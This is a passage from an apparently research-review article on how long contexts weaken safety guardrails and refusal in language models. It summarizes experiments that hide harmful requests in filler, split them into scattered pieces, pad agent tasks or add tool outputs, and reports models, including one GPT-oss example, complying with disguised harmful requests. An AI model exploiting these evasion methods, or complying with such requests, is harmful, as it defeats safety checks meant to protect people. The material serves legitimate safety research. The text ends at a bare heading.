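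Related text does cause the expected harm in other tasks. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of on-topic but misleading documents in a set while keeping the total length fixed, and found that even a few made a model's answers worse. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that relevant context can make chat models less safe. This doesn't contradict the guardrail finding, because a chat model can use relevant material to carry out a harmful request, whereas a guardrail doesn't use it that way.

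To check whether the decline is specific to encyclopedia text, Chen and colleagues embedded 800 texts from their pool in three other kinds of filler and tested six of the guardrails. With real chatbot conversations as filler, unsafe recall fell from 68.7% at 256 words to 27.3% at 32,768. It fell from 83.7% to 49.0% with source code and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese Wikipedia. In the main benchmark, recall for the same six models fell from 78.6% to 28.8% with English Wikipedia. The figures for the new fillers are based on only 50 unsafe texts per length, so small differences mean little.

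However, the gap between code and conversation is already 15 points at 256 words, where length is hardly a factor. A harmful request in plain English stands out from source code, but in a chat log it is surrounded by other requests. Surrounding text that resembles the request in form may therefore make it harder to detect, even though text on a similar topic seems to make it easier. A distraction effect that depends on format is still possible.

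### Finding harmful sentences in a list

In *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) set a harder task, which required models to locate harm as well as notice it. They gave three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The prompt defined the kind of harm to look for, which was hate speech, offensive language or toxic comments, depending on the dataset.

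For comparison, the models also judged sentences one at a time, half of them harmful. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sentences that were harmful.

| Model | Hate speech: recall | Precision | Toxic comments: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 92% | 61% | 98% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 | 79% | 72% | 93% | 88% |
| Mistral | 93% | 62% | 97% | 77% |

When Llama 3 and Mistral judged sentences one at a time, they rarely missed a harmful one but flagged many harmless ones. Llama 3's figures for hate speech imply that it flagged about 60% of the harmless sentences. If only 5% of sentences were harmful, the same flagging rates would give a precision of about 7%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that the one-at-a-time method often had a precision below 30% when harmful sentences were scarcer, while its recall often stayed above 85%.

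Recall was lower on all three datasets when the models received the sentences in one list rather than one at a time, though precision was sometimes better in lists of up to 1,500 tokens. Recall fell further as the lists grew. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested Llama 3 on lists of up to 6,000 tokens and the other two models on lists of up to 30,000. A revised version of the paper reports the same patterns with Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 3.

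One experiment kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, increasing the total from 20 sentences to as many as 200. Precision and recall fell in all three models. Precision fell partly because more harmless sentences create more chances for false alarms. This does not explain the fall in recall, which dilution predicts, although the greater length of the lists may also have contributed.

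Another experiment kept the length fixed and raised the proportion of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%. Recall and precision both rose. These gains don't clearly support dilution, because the softmax formula divides attention among all the sentences, and replacing harmless sentences with higher-scoring harmful ones leaves less for each. For example, in a list of 100 sentences of equal length where each harmful sentence scores 2 higher than a harmless one, each harmful sentence receives 5.6% of the attention when there are five and 1.8% when there are 50. More attention to each harmful sentence therefore can't explain the rise in recall, at least not in a single reading by one head. The models may instead have lowered their threshold for flagging harm when the list contained a lot of it, which would resemble the priming effect in guardrails.

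In this example, the total attention on the harmful sentences rises from 28% to 88%. The total is the relevant figure for a guardrail, which gives one verdict on the whole input.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser report that the models' macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing harmful and harmless sentences, peaked when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. Beyond that point the models kept getting better at finding harm but mislabelled more of the harmless sentences.

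In these experiments, the models were better at estimating how much harm a list contained than at locating it, which is the most useful finding for the attention explanation. Even in diluted lists, they flagged close to the true number of harmful sentences, but many of the sentences they chose were harmless. If a model flags exactly as many sentences as are harmful, it flags one harmless sentence for every harmful one it misses.

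Attention that spreads evenly over a list would produce this pattern. An attention head that averages over all the sentences can detect that a tenth of them are harmful, at any length, but can't identify which ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest a lack of "attention fidelity" as a possible cause, but they didn't measure attention. If guardrails rely on a similar average, that could explain their failures. A 100-word harmful passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input, so the estimated overall level of harm would be near zero, even though a guardrail should flag an input that contains any harm.

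Ghorbanpour and Fraser assembled the lists from unrelated sentences, so they lack the continuity of a real document. Writing out dozens of numbers in order is also difficult, so some omissions may be errors in listing the numbers rather than failures to recognize harm. Subtle harm was harder to detect even in single sentences, where Qwen2.5 caught 89% of explicit hate speech but 69% of implicit hate speech.

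### Why some guardrails held up

Chen and colleagues single out GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and PolyGuard-7B as robust to long contexts. The first is an OpenAI model that applies a safety policy supplied in its prompt and reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Its unsafe recall fell by only 5 points as inputs grew to 16,384 words. Recall fell another 10 points at the longest length, but 6.5% of the model's outputs at that length were unreadable, which could account for most or all of the second drop.

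Written reasoning can help against dilution because a model that quotes the harmful words while it reasons puts a copy of them close to the verdict, where later tokens can attend to it. But reasoning isn't sufficient. GuardReasoner-8B and NemotronReasoning-4B also explain their verdicts, and they lost 44 and 63 points. In Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), *AprielGuard*, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail caught 96% of unsafe inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when it answered directly, but only 78% when it reasoned first.

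AprielGuard's 96% recall shows that a small guardrail can do well on long inputs, though the test was probably easier than Chen and colleagues' benchmark. AprielGuard's test contained only 282 inputs, which the developers built themselves by inserting harmful material into reports and conversations. The model's recall was lower, at 89%, on public benchmarks of mostly short texts.

Kasundra and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B on records of AI agents at work, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. It caught 46% of the unsafe records, compared with 86% of unsafe inputs on the public benchmarks. LlamaGuard3-8B caught 23%, compared with 68% on the benchmarks. These records differ from the public benchmarks in much more than length, but the results show that GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's resilience to Wikipedia filler doesn't carry over to every long input.

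PolyGuard-7B held up at least partly for a different reason. It was biased toward answering "unsafe" from the start and wrongly flagged a third of safe texts at 256 words, so its harm signal could weaken considerably before the verdict changed. Its attention to the harmful passage still fell, as it did in all six guardrails whose internals Chen and colleagues examined.

The threshold for labeling text unsafe can affect how much recall Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B loses on long inputs. Its strict and loose settings apply different thresholds to the same outputs. At 4,096 words, the strict setting kept 91% of its initial unsafe recall, while the loose setting kept 70%. At 16,384 words, they kept 72% and 55%.

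Measured by $d'$, PolyGuard isn't robust. Its score falls from 1.84 to 0.77, below LlamaGuard3-8B's at the longest input length. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard falls from 1.86 to 1.33 even with unreadable outputs counted against it, so its resilience seems real. PolyGuard also uses YaRN, which helps keep attention selective, but YaRN can't be the whole explanation either, because YuFeng-XGuard-8B loses 51 points with the same YaRN setting.

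### What detection tests can tell us about chat models

A guardrail only has to recognize harm, so these results make it plausible that chat models of similar size and design also fail to recognize harm in long inputs. Some of these chat models share a base model with the guardrails.

These experiments don't show how often this happens. A guardrail is instructed to look for harm, which should raise the relevance scores of harmful words, so a chat model without such instructions could miss more harmful text. But the most widely used chat models are far larger than these guardrails, and larger models can be much better at finding it.

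Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instructed three Gemini 2.5 models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some requests were short, and others were embedded in code that brought the input close to a million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the short requests and 6.1% of the embedded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and 13.4%. The smaller Flash-Lite missed 11.4% and 55.4%. The short and long sets used different requests, so the slight improvements in Flash and Pro are weak evidence that longer inputs helped, but neither model had a drop in detection close to that of small guardrail models.

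Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found in *The Illusion of Robustness* that irrelevant context barely changed the average accuracy of leading models but flipped some of their individual answers. A model that misses 6% of harmful requests in both short and long inputs may therefore be missing different requests in each.

Kramár and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect the same requests. Their attention probe takes a softmax-weighted average over all tokens, much like an attention head at the decision token. After training on short text, it missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. The same design trained on long text missed 1.3% of long attacks, so the activations still contained information about the harm, and the first probe lost it in the averaging. Under the softmax formula, a 50-token request needs a score advantage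 of about 9.9 to keep half of the weight when the input has 950,000 other tokens. Training on short text does little to teach a probe so large an advantage, and the same may be true of guardrails and of chat models' safety training.

Detection scores also can't be converted into refusal rates, because the right response to a harmful passage depends on its role in the input. A guardrail in this benchmark should answer "unsafe" wherever the passage appears. A chat model should refuse if the passage is the user's request, but it can often summarize a court record that quotes a threat.

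## Experiments on refusal in long prompts and agent sessions

Attention dilution can make a chat model comply with a harmful request only if it weakens the attention heads that detect harm more than those that identify the user's request. A model that misses the request entirely cannot fulfil it, and most tests count its reply as safe.

The softmax formula allows such selective dilution. Suppose the tokens of a 50-token request each score 8 above the filler in a head that retrieves requests, and 4 above it in a harm-detection head. With 200 filler tokens, both heads give the request more than 90% of their attention. With 32,000, the retrieval head still gives it 82%, while the harm-detection head gives it 8%. A question that points the model toward the request should widen the gap, because it raises the request's score in heads that follow the question but may not raise it in harm-detection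 heads.

### Requests that the model has to piece together

Fu and colleagues hid harmful requests word for word in book text and tested 15 models. On average, the models did not fulfill 96% of the requests at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini-3-flash accounts for more than half of the drop, and the other 14 models still averaged 97% at 64,000 tokens.

Models did much worse when Fu and colleagues divided the same 100 requests into pieces and scattered them through the text. No piece stated the whole aim, and the final question was still neutral, so a model had to combine the pieces to discover what it was helping with. The table shows the percentage of requests left unfulfilled for six of the 15 models. Each figure averages three versions of the test, which differ in how much the model has to infer.

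| Model | Stated outright, 64,000 tokens | In pieces, no book text | In pieces, 16,000 tokens | In pieces, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 91 | 8 | 19 | 22 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| Average of all 15 | 95 | 55 | 43 | 42 |

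On average, dividing the requests caused a 45-point drop without any filler, and adding 64,000 tokens of book text caused a further 13-point drop. Dilution can't explain the larger drop, because without book text the pieces compete for attention only with one another and a short question.

In many of these cases there is also no harmful passage to dilute. A separate model checked 300 divided requests and found a piece that hinted at harm in 161 of them. The other 139 contain no harmful words for an attention head to pick up, so the chat model has to recognize the harm at a later position, after it has combined the pieces.

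Fu and colleagues also tested whether the models could still find and combine the pieces. They wrote harmless counterparts to the requests, divided them in the same way, and checked whether GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini-3-flash could reconstruct the aim. All three succeeded 95% to 100% of the time at every length. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b could reconstruct nearly all of the harmless aims, but it fulfilled 60% of the harmful ones. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests few test cases, so the results rule out a collapse in the models' ability to find and combine the pieces, but not a slight decline.

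This control excludes the simplest version of the attention explanation, in which the model loses all access to the relevant text. Selective dilution is still possible, and it could explain why filler lowered performance more on divided requests (13 points) than on stated ones (5 points). A request that states its aim probably produces a strong harm signal, which can weaken considerably more than the signal from a divided request before it falls below the threshold for refusal.

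The effect of filler varied by model. Between the shortest and longest inputs, 12 of the 15 models became less safe on requests split into pieces, and GPT-oss-120b dropped by 51 points. Qwen3-next-80b-thinking and Gemini-2.5-flash became safer by 16 and 14 points. This may be because they failed to combine the pieces in long inputs, but Fu and colleagues did not run the harmless control on these two models.

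### What additional reasoning changed

GPT-oss models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. For GPT-oss-120b, raising it from low to high increased the share of divided requests left unfulfilled from 72% to 92% without filler, and from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens. The gain at 64,000 tokens is larger even after allowing for the lower starting point, since the odds of a safe reply rose about 12-fold, compared with 4.5-fold without filler.

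Dilution offers one explanation for why more reasoning helps, since written reasoning can copy the scattered pieces of a request close to the decision, as it can for guardrails. But a published example from GPT-oss-20b suggests that gathering the pieces isn't enough. With 64,000 tokens of context and low effort, the model correctly noted in its reasoning that the user seemed to want a procedure for exploiting a software flaw, then supplied one. At medium and high effort it wrote similar summaries, but also considered what its safety policy allowed, and refused. The additional reasoning helped in this case because the model used it to judge the request, which it had already located at low effort.

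A classification of GPT-oss-20b's replies at 16,000 tokens fits this account. At low reasoning effort, 7% of replies were safe. In 73%, the model combined the pieces without recognizing the result as harmful, and in 20% it gave a warning but complied anyway. At high effort, 76% were safe, while unrecognized harm fell to 13% and compliance with a warning fell to 10%. Most of the improvement came from better recognition of harm. This favours the rival explanation based on unstated intent, although it doesn't show why the model so often failed to recognize harm at low effort.

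### Harmful instructions about real documents

*LongSafety* pairs each harmful instruction with web documents on the same subject, which is closer to ordinary use than hiding requests in unrelated book text. Its 1,543 cases average 5,424 words and cover six kinds of task, including answering questions, summarizing and role-playing. Lu and colleagues placed each instruction once before the document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both replies were safe.

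The 16 models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. On average, the models were safe in 70% of cases when they received the instruction alone and in 35% when they also received the document. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best with documents, at 78%, and every model outside the Claude 3.5 family scored below 55%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% without the document to 13% with it.

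Some of this drop is an artefact of the scoring, since each case with a document gives the model two chances to fail. If the two replies were independent and the document had no effect, a model that is safe 70% of the time would pass both only 49% of the time. Applying this calculation to each model predicts an average of 51%, so scoring alone could account for up to 19 of the 35 points lost. It could explain the entire loss in Mixtral-8x7B, whose score fell from 45% to 20%, but not the loss in Llama-3.1-8B, which should still have scored 55%. Tasks such as summarizing and rewriting also make less sense without a document, which probably makes a safe reply to the bare instruction more likely.

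Two smaller experiments in *LongSafety* are more useful for testing the attention explanation. One gave two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models the same 400 instructions with random words, unrelated documents or related documents of equal length. All four models were least safe with related documents, and random words and unrelated documents gave similar results. The differences were small for the Llama models. Since the Llama models lost so much safety on the full benchmark, meaningless filler must have caused much of that loss, as dilution predicts. The GPT-4o models were much more sensitive to the documents' content.

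In the other experiment, Lu and colleagues varied context length. They ranked the paragraphs of 200 long documents by relevance and built contexts of different lengths from the most relevant ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. If attention scores stay fixed, dilution should continue as text accumulates, so it doesn't fit the GPT-4o results well. Related material may instead give the model information it can use in an answer, or make the request look like a legitimate question about a document. But the paragraphs added to make the contexts longer were less relevant, so weaker distraction could have offset some of the additional dilution.

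### Recognizing harm and choosing a safe answer

In a different project also called *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate failures to recognize harm from failures to act on it. Their benchmark, LongSafetyBench, has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on texts that average 41,900 tokens. Its ten tasks cover misleading questions about harmless texts, texts with harmful material inserted, and texts that are harmful throughout.

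Each question typically has four options. One reflects a misunderstanding of the task, one reflects a failure to find the relevant information, one shows awareness of the danger but is still unsafe, and one is safe. The benchmark reports how often a model picks either of the last two, which counts as recognizing harm, and how often it picks the safe one.

Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters picked an option that recognized harm in 56% to 73% of cases, but picked the safe option in only 37% to 51%. Depending on the model, 15% to 32% of answers recognized the harm but were still unsafe. Failures to recognize harm were also common, but weakened attention to the harmful text need not be the cause when an unsafe answer acknowledges the danger. The format makes recognition easier than in real use because the options mention the risk, and a model that guessed would appear to recognize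 harm half of the time.

Raising the length limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens changed the safe-response score by less than 2 points in four of the six models. The score rose by 6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 5 in Llama-3.2-3B. These results are weak evidence about dilution because the limit didn't control the amount of filler. The test cut the middle out of any text over the limit, so raising the limit didn't change texts that already fit. In longer texts, it may have restored part of the harmful material along with the filler.

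### Agents that receive padded tasks

Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email program. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how filler affects agents. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks and their harmless counterparts, in which the tools are simulated. They chose the easiest form of each task, which includes detailed instructions and names the first tool to call, so that agents would rarely fail for lack of planning ability. They then padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler, which consisted of random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or other task descriptions.

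With random tokens after the task, refusal rates moved in different directions:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% (final figure uncertain) | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's 128,000-token limit | Fell by about 10 points |
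| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The paper gives two incompatible figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. The rate is about 10% in the abstract but half its original level, which would be about 40%, in the results section. Under either figure, the model refused less but did not become more dangerous at that length, because its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks had collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and it accomplished almost nothing.

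This loss of general ability makes refusal rates hard to interpret. In AgentHarm, the harmful passage is the task itself, so padding that hides the harm can also hide the instructions. An agent that loses track of its task may produce an irrelevant answer, which counts as neither a refusal nor a success. It may also say it can't help because the input makes no sense, which a judge could mistake for a safety refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals.

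The padding doesn't seem to have made GPT-4.1-nano more willing to do harm. Its performance on harmless tasks halved, and its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. If these two effects were independent, its score on harmful tasks should have dropped to about a third of its original level, which is what happened.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the pattern that selective dilution predicts. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored slightly higher on harmful tasks. This effect had disappeared by the time the padding approached the model's context limit.

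Some agents refused only after calling at least one tool, and these delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals in longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Padding may weaken the harm signal when the agent first reads the task, and the agent's own actions may later bring the harmful aim back to its attention. But few refusals were delayed overall, and an agent may also refuse late because it started with a harmless search and only later reached the harmful step.

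The content of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by relevant articles, random tokens and then other task descriptions. Text that looks like a competing task thus reduced performance the most, which resembles the distraction that Liu found in retrieval. However, it affected the agent's ability to carry out harmful tasks rather than its ability to recognize harm.

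A better measure would be the refusal rate on harmful tasks whose harmless counterparts the agent still completes at the same context length. This would exclude most cases in which the agent could no longer do the task.

### Tool calls and repeated requests

Agents also add filler to their own context, because every tool call returns more material. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on about 7,900 harmful requests with images from three benchmarks. Each model answered the requests once without tools and once with access to four tools for labeling images, zooming in, reading text in images and running code.

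Access to tools raised the average rate of refusal failures by 5.7 points, from 32.3% to 38.0%. The rate rose for every model on every benchmark. The average increase ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.8% to 25.5%. The increase depended little on the wording of the instructions. In five proprietary models, it was 4.2 points with detailed instructions and 3.8 with minimal ones.

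Takehi and colleagues propose "context dilution" as one cause, meaning that the original request becomes less prominent as tool outputs accumulate. They took the requests that a model had refused without tools and grouped them by the number of tool calls it made when tools were available. Failures were close to zero when the model made no tool calls, and became more frequent with one, two, and three or more calls.

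This pattern would appear even if tool outputs had no effect. The models chose how many tools to call, and a model that immediately recognizes a harmful request has little reason to examine the image. Sessions without tool calls would therefore be mostly refusals, while those with many calls would mostly involve requests whose harm the model hadn't noticed.

Limiting the analysis to requests that the model refused without tools removes only those it consistently fails, and many of the rest are borderline. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 228 requests with tools that it had refused without them, but it also refused 96 that it had failed on without them. Requiring a fixed number of tool calls before each answer would be a fairer test. The overall increase of 5.7 points doesn't have this problem, because every model received the same requests in both conditions.

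Takehi and colleagues used a fake zoom tool as a control to test whether the content of tool outputs matters. The real tool returned an enlarged part of the image, while the fake one returned the original image unchanged. The failure rates were nearly identical, at 34.0% and 34.2%. They concluded that calling a tool matters more than what it returns.

This result is compatible with dilution, since both tools add material to the context. It is less compatible with the idea that close-up details distract the model from the request. But the fake tool also gives the model a second copy of the original image, which often carries part of the harmful meaning. If the problem were that the original input had lost attention share, the second copy should have helped, and it didn't.

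Repeating the whole request did reduce refusal failures in all models, by an average of 7.6%. In this further experiment, Takehi and colleagues discarded the agent's final answer, presented the original image and question again in a new user message with no mention of safety, and asked for another answer with the tools switched off.

The 7.6% is probably a relative reduction, though the paper doesn't specify whether it is relative or in percentage points. A drop of 7.6 points would bring the average to 30.4%, below the rate without tools, but the paper describes the remedy as partial. A relative reduction of 7.6% would bring it to about 35.1%, undoing roughly half of the increase.

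Dilution predicts this improvement, because repetition puts a second copy of the harmful words close to the decision token. However, repetition also returns the request to the end of the last user message, where most harmful requests presumably appeared in chat models' safety training. The improvement could therefore come from a more familiar format. It might also have occurred in models without tools, in which case it would not specifically reverse an effect of tool outputs. Repeating the request to models without tools, or sending a new message that doesn't repeat it, would help separate these possibilities.

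Takehi and colleagues also suggest that tool results shift the model's focus away from safety. To test this, they took requests that a model refused both with and without tools and compared how its replies began. Without tools, 56% of the replies began with a direct refusal and 26% with a safety concern. With tools, 37% began with a direct refusal, 10% with a safety concern, and 52% with a description of the image. This resembles distraction by another task, but a reply's opening is only indirect evidence of what the model attended to, and all of these replies ended in refusal.

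### Longer sessions

In long sessions, agents also have to keep following rules they received at the start. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this in 12 models investigating a simulated server fault. In their second turn, the agents read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points.

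Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number every time. If safety rules lose their effect in the same way, an agent could still appear to be following its instructions. However, formatting rules are unrelated to harm, and models aren't specially trained to obey them as they are to refuse harmful requests.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution but did not measure attention, and one of the experiment's controls better supports distraction. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, raised the violation rate by 13 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 in Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage then replaced these with descriptions that had the same structure but no cloud-computing content. The replacements were somewhat longer but had much less effect. The content of the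 original descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the increase, so token count can explain only the rest.

The difference between requirements and prohibitions may come entirely from the agent copying its own earlier replies, a harmless form of learning by example, rather than from the policy text. By turn 16, the context contains many replies that include the incident number, and the agent can copy this pattern. Replies that avoid bullet points don't provide an equally visible pattern to copy.

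AI developers also test refusal over several turns. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model kept high rates of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests and that its multi-turn behaviour was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. But a multi-turn score can't isolate the effect of length, because the user's later messages also change what the model is responding to.

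In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, allowing more turns raised the rate of unsafe behaviour from 5% to 22% in GPT-4o and from 12% to 41% in Claude Haiku 4.5. The simulated user reads each reply and adapts to it. When the user couldn't see the replies, the rate fell from 22% to 11% in GPT-4o and from 4% to 1% in Claude Opus 4.6. At least half of the unsafe behaviour in these two models therefore depended on the user's adaptation. The rest includes the effect of the extra turns themselves, since each one gives the agent another chance to fail.

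## Experiments that vary where the harmful text sits

As tool outputs accumulate in an agent's context, the amount of filler grows and the user's request gets farther from the decision token. Either change could weaken the harm signal. Moving a harmful passage within an input of constant length isolates the effect of position. Any such effect must have a cause other than filler taking attention from the passage at the decision token. That competition alone would not depend on where the passage sits, because the softmax sums over the competing tokens regardless of their order.

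### The lost-in-the-middle effect

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. (This is not the Liu who ran the 2026 retrieval tests.) Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. Models usually did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with position. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

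In a second test, models had to retrieve one value from a list of random key-value pairs. With 300 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% at the worst position, while Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position. Placing the query before the list as well as after it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy to 100%, since tokens attend only to earlier text, so a query that comes first can affect how the model encodes each pair. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia questions.

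The shape of the effect has varied in later studies. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) studied how much each input token influences the output. Its theory predicts broad, often U-shaped profiles of influence across the input, and these predictions closely matched measurements in 30 combinations of model and dataset. These profiles don't measure accuracy, since a model can answer correctly from a passage whose influence is below average.

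### Why position matters

One cause is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every position can therefore attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the advantage of early tokens grows over successive layers.

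A small calculation shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose all scores are equal, so that position $j$ gives a weight of $1/j$ to each token it can attend to. In a single layer, the last of $L$ tokens gives every token the same weight, $1/L$. Over two layers, token $i$ reaches the last position through every position from $i$ onward, with a total weight of

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=i}^{L}\frac{1}{j}$$

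With 1,000 tokens, the first has about 11 times the influence of the 500th, although no token is more relevant than any other. The first token benefits because the positions just after it have few other tokens to attend to. The residual stream reduces this advantage by carrying each position's own content forward. If each layer mixes that content equally with the output of attention, the ratio falls from 11 to about 3.5. When Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted influence in real models, letting the residual stream's weight vary reduced the mismatch with measured influence by about 85%, compared with versions that ignored the residual stream or gave it a fixed weight.

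Many position encodings lower the attention score between distant tokens, which favours text near the decision token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* finds that this only partly offsets the advantage of early tokens. Together, the two effects can leave text in the middle with the least influence.

*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) connects the bias toward early positions with attention sinks. A sink doesn't directly help a model recognize a harmful passage at the start of a document, though, because the attention it absorbs doesn't reach the passage.

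Training also plays a part. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) retrained Mistral-7B on questions about segments of roughly 128 tokens within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This largely removed the weakness in the middle, so the architecture doesn't make it inevitable. The weakness can also occur without a causal mask. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, which processes its input without one. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position on inputs within its training length, but on longer inputs it was less accurate when the relevant text was in the middle.

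Safety training could add its own bias, because the harmful text in a short training example usually sits right next to the formatting markers at both ends of the message. A passage in the middle of a long document is not next to the markers at either end.

### Position in guardrail inputs

Chen and colleagues placed unsafe texts at the start of the filler, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They measured the "edge-middle gap", the average unsafe recall at the two ends minus the average at the three inner positions. The gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384 for prompts, and from 0.1 to 17.9 for model replies.

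The small gaps at 256 words result partly from the experimental design. Unsafe replies in the source datasets average between 60 and 270 words, so many of them nearly fill a 256-word input, leaving little room to vary their position.

Guardrails caught harmful prompts best at the start or end. They caught harmful replies best at the start at every length, but did no better at the end than in the middle. For replies, averaging the two ends therefore understates the advantage of the start. If recall at the end equalled recall in the middle, a 17.9-point gap between that average and the middle would mean that recall was about 36 points higher at the start than in the middle.

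Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to chat formatting. They think guardrails use both ends of a user's turn to locate instructions but rely mainly on the opening of a reply for safety cues. This is plausible, since the first words of a reply often show whether the model has complied. They didn't test this explanation by changing the formatting.

The advantage of placing harmful text at the end of the prompt shrank sharply at 32,768 words. Recall there fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3%, and the gap averaged over prompts and replies narrowed from 24.4 points to 17.1. Context limits may explain part of this. An English text of 32,768 words has more than 40,000 tokens, but Qwen3-8B, the base model of several of the guardrails, natively handles only 32,768 tokens. If the software truncated some inputs, it could have removed the end of the prompt and the harmful text with it. Unreadable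 outputs also became more common at this length.

To avoid these complications, Chen and colleagues used only the results at 8,192 and 16,384 words to sort models into three groups:

| Group | Models named | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in the middle | NemotronReasoning-4B, GuardReasoner-8B, YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Edge-middle gaps of 44, 38 and 38 points |
| Robust | GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, PolyGuard-7B | Recall holds up across positions |
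| Total collapse | WildGuard-7B, ShieldGemma-9B | Recall near zero at every position |

Results from the last group can't show whether position matters, because recall near zero has no room to vary. The first group is more informative and includes NemotronReasoning-4B and GuardReasoner-8B, whose written reasoning did not prevent large losses on long inputs. Their weakness when harmful text is in the middle suggests why, since a model can copy the harmful words into its reasoning only if it has found them.

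Judging by the benchmark's sample counts, each unsafe text appears at only one position, with about 150 unsafe prompts per position at each length. Comparing positions therefore means comparing different texts. Chance could explain much of a 6.7-point gap but could hardly explain a 30.9-point gap.

### Position in a list of sentences

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, another version of their study of numbered lists, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) concentrated the harmful sentences in the first, second or last third of a list. They kept the length at 1,500 tokens and the harmful share at 25%. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 detected harm best in the first third, less well in the second and worst in the last. Mistral generally followed the same order, but did slightly better in the second third than in the first on offensive language and toxic comments.

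Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that Mistral's sliding-window attention covers the middle more densely. This is probably wrong, because version 0.3, which they tested, has no sliding window, and the original Mistral 7B's window of 4,096 tokens was longer than the whole list.

Models could have done better on sentences near the beginning because of how the task was set up rather than because of attention to harm. They had to write the sentence numbers in ascending order, so a model that stopped too early would miss sentences near the end. The instructions and the definition of harm also came before the list, so the first sentences were closest to them. Asking for the numbers in descending order would test the first possibility, and moving the instructions to the end would test the second. The lists were also 1,500 tokens long, much shorter than the inputs on which guardrails showed their largest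 gaps.

### Position and refusal

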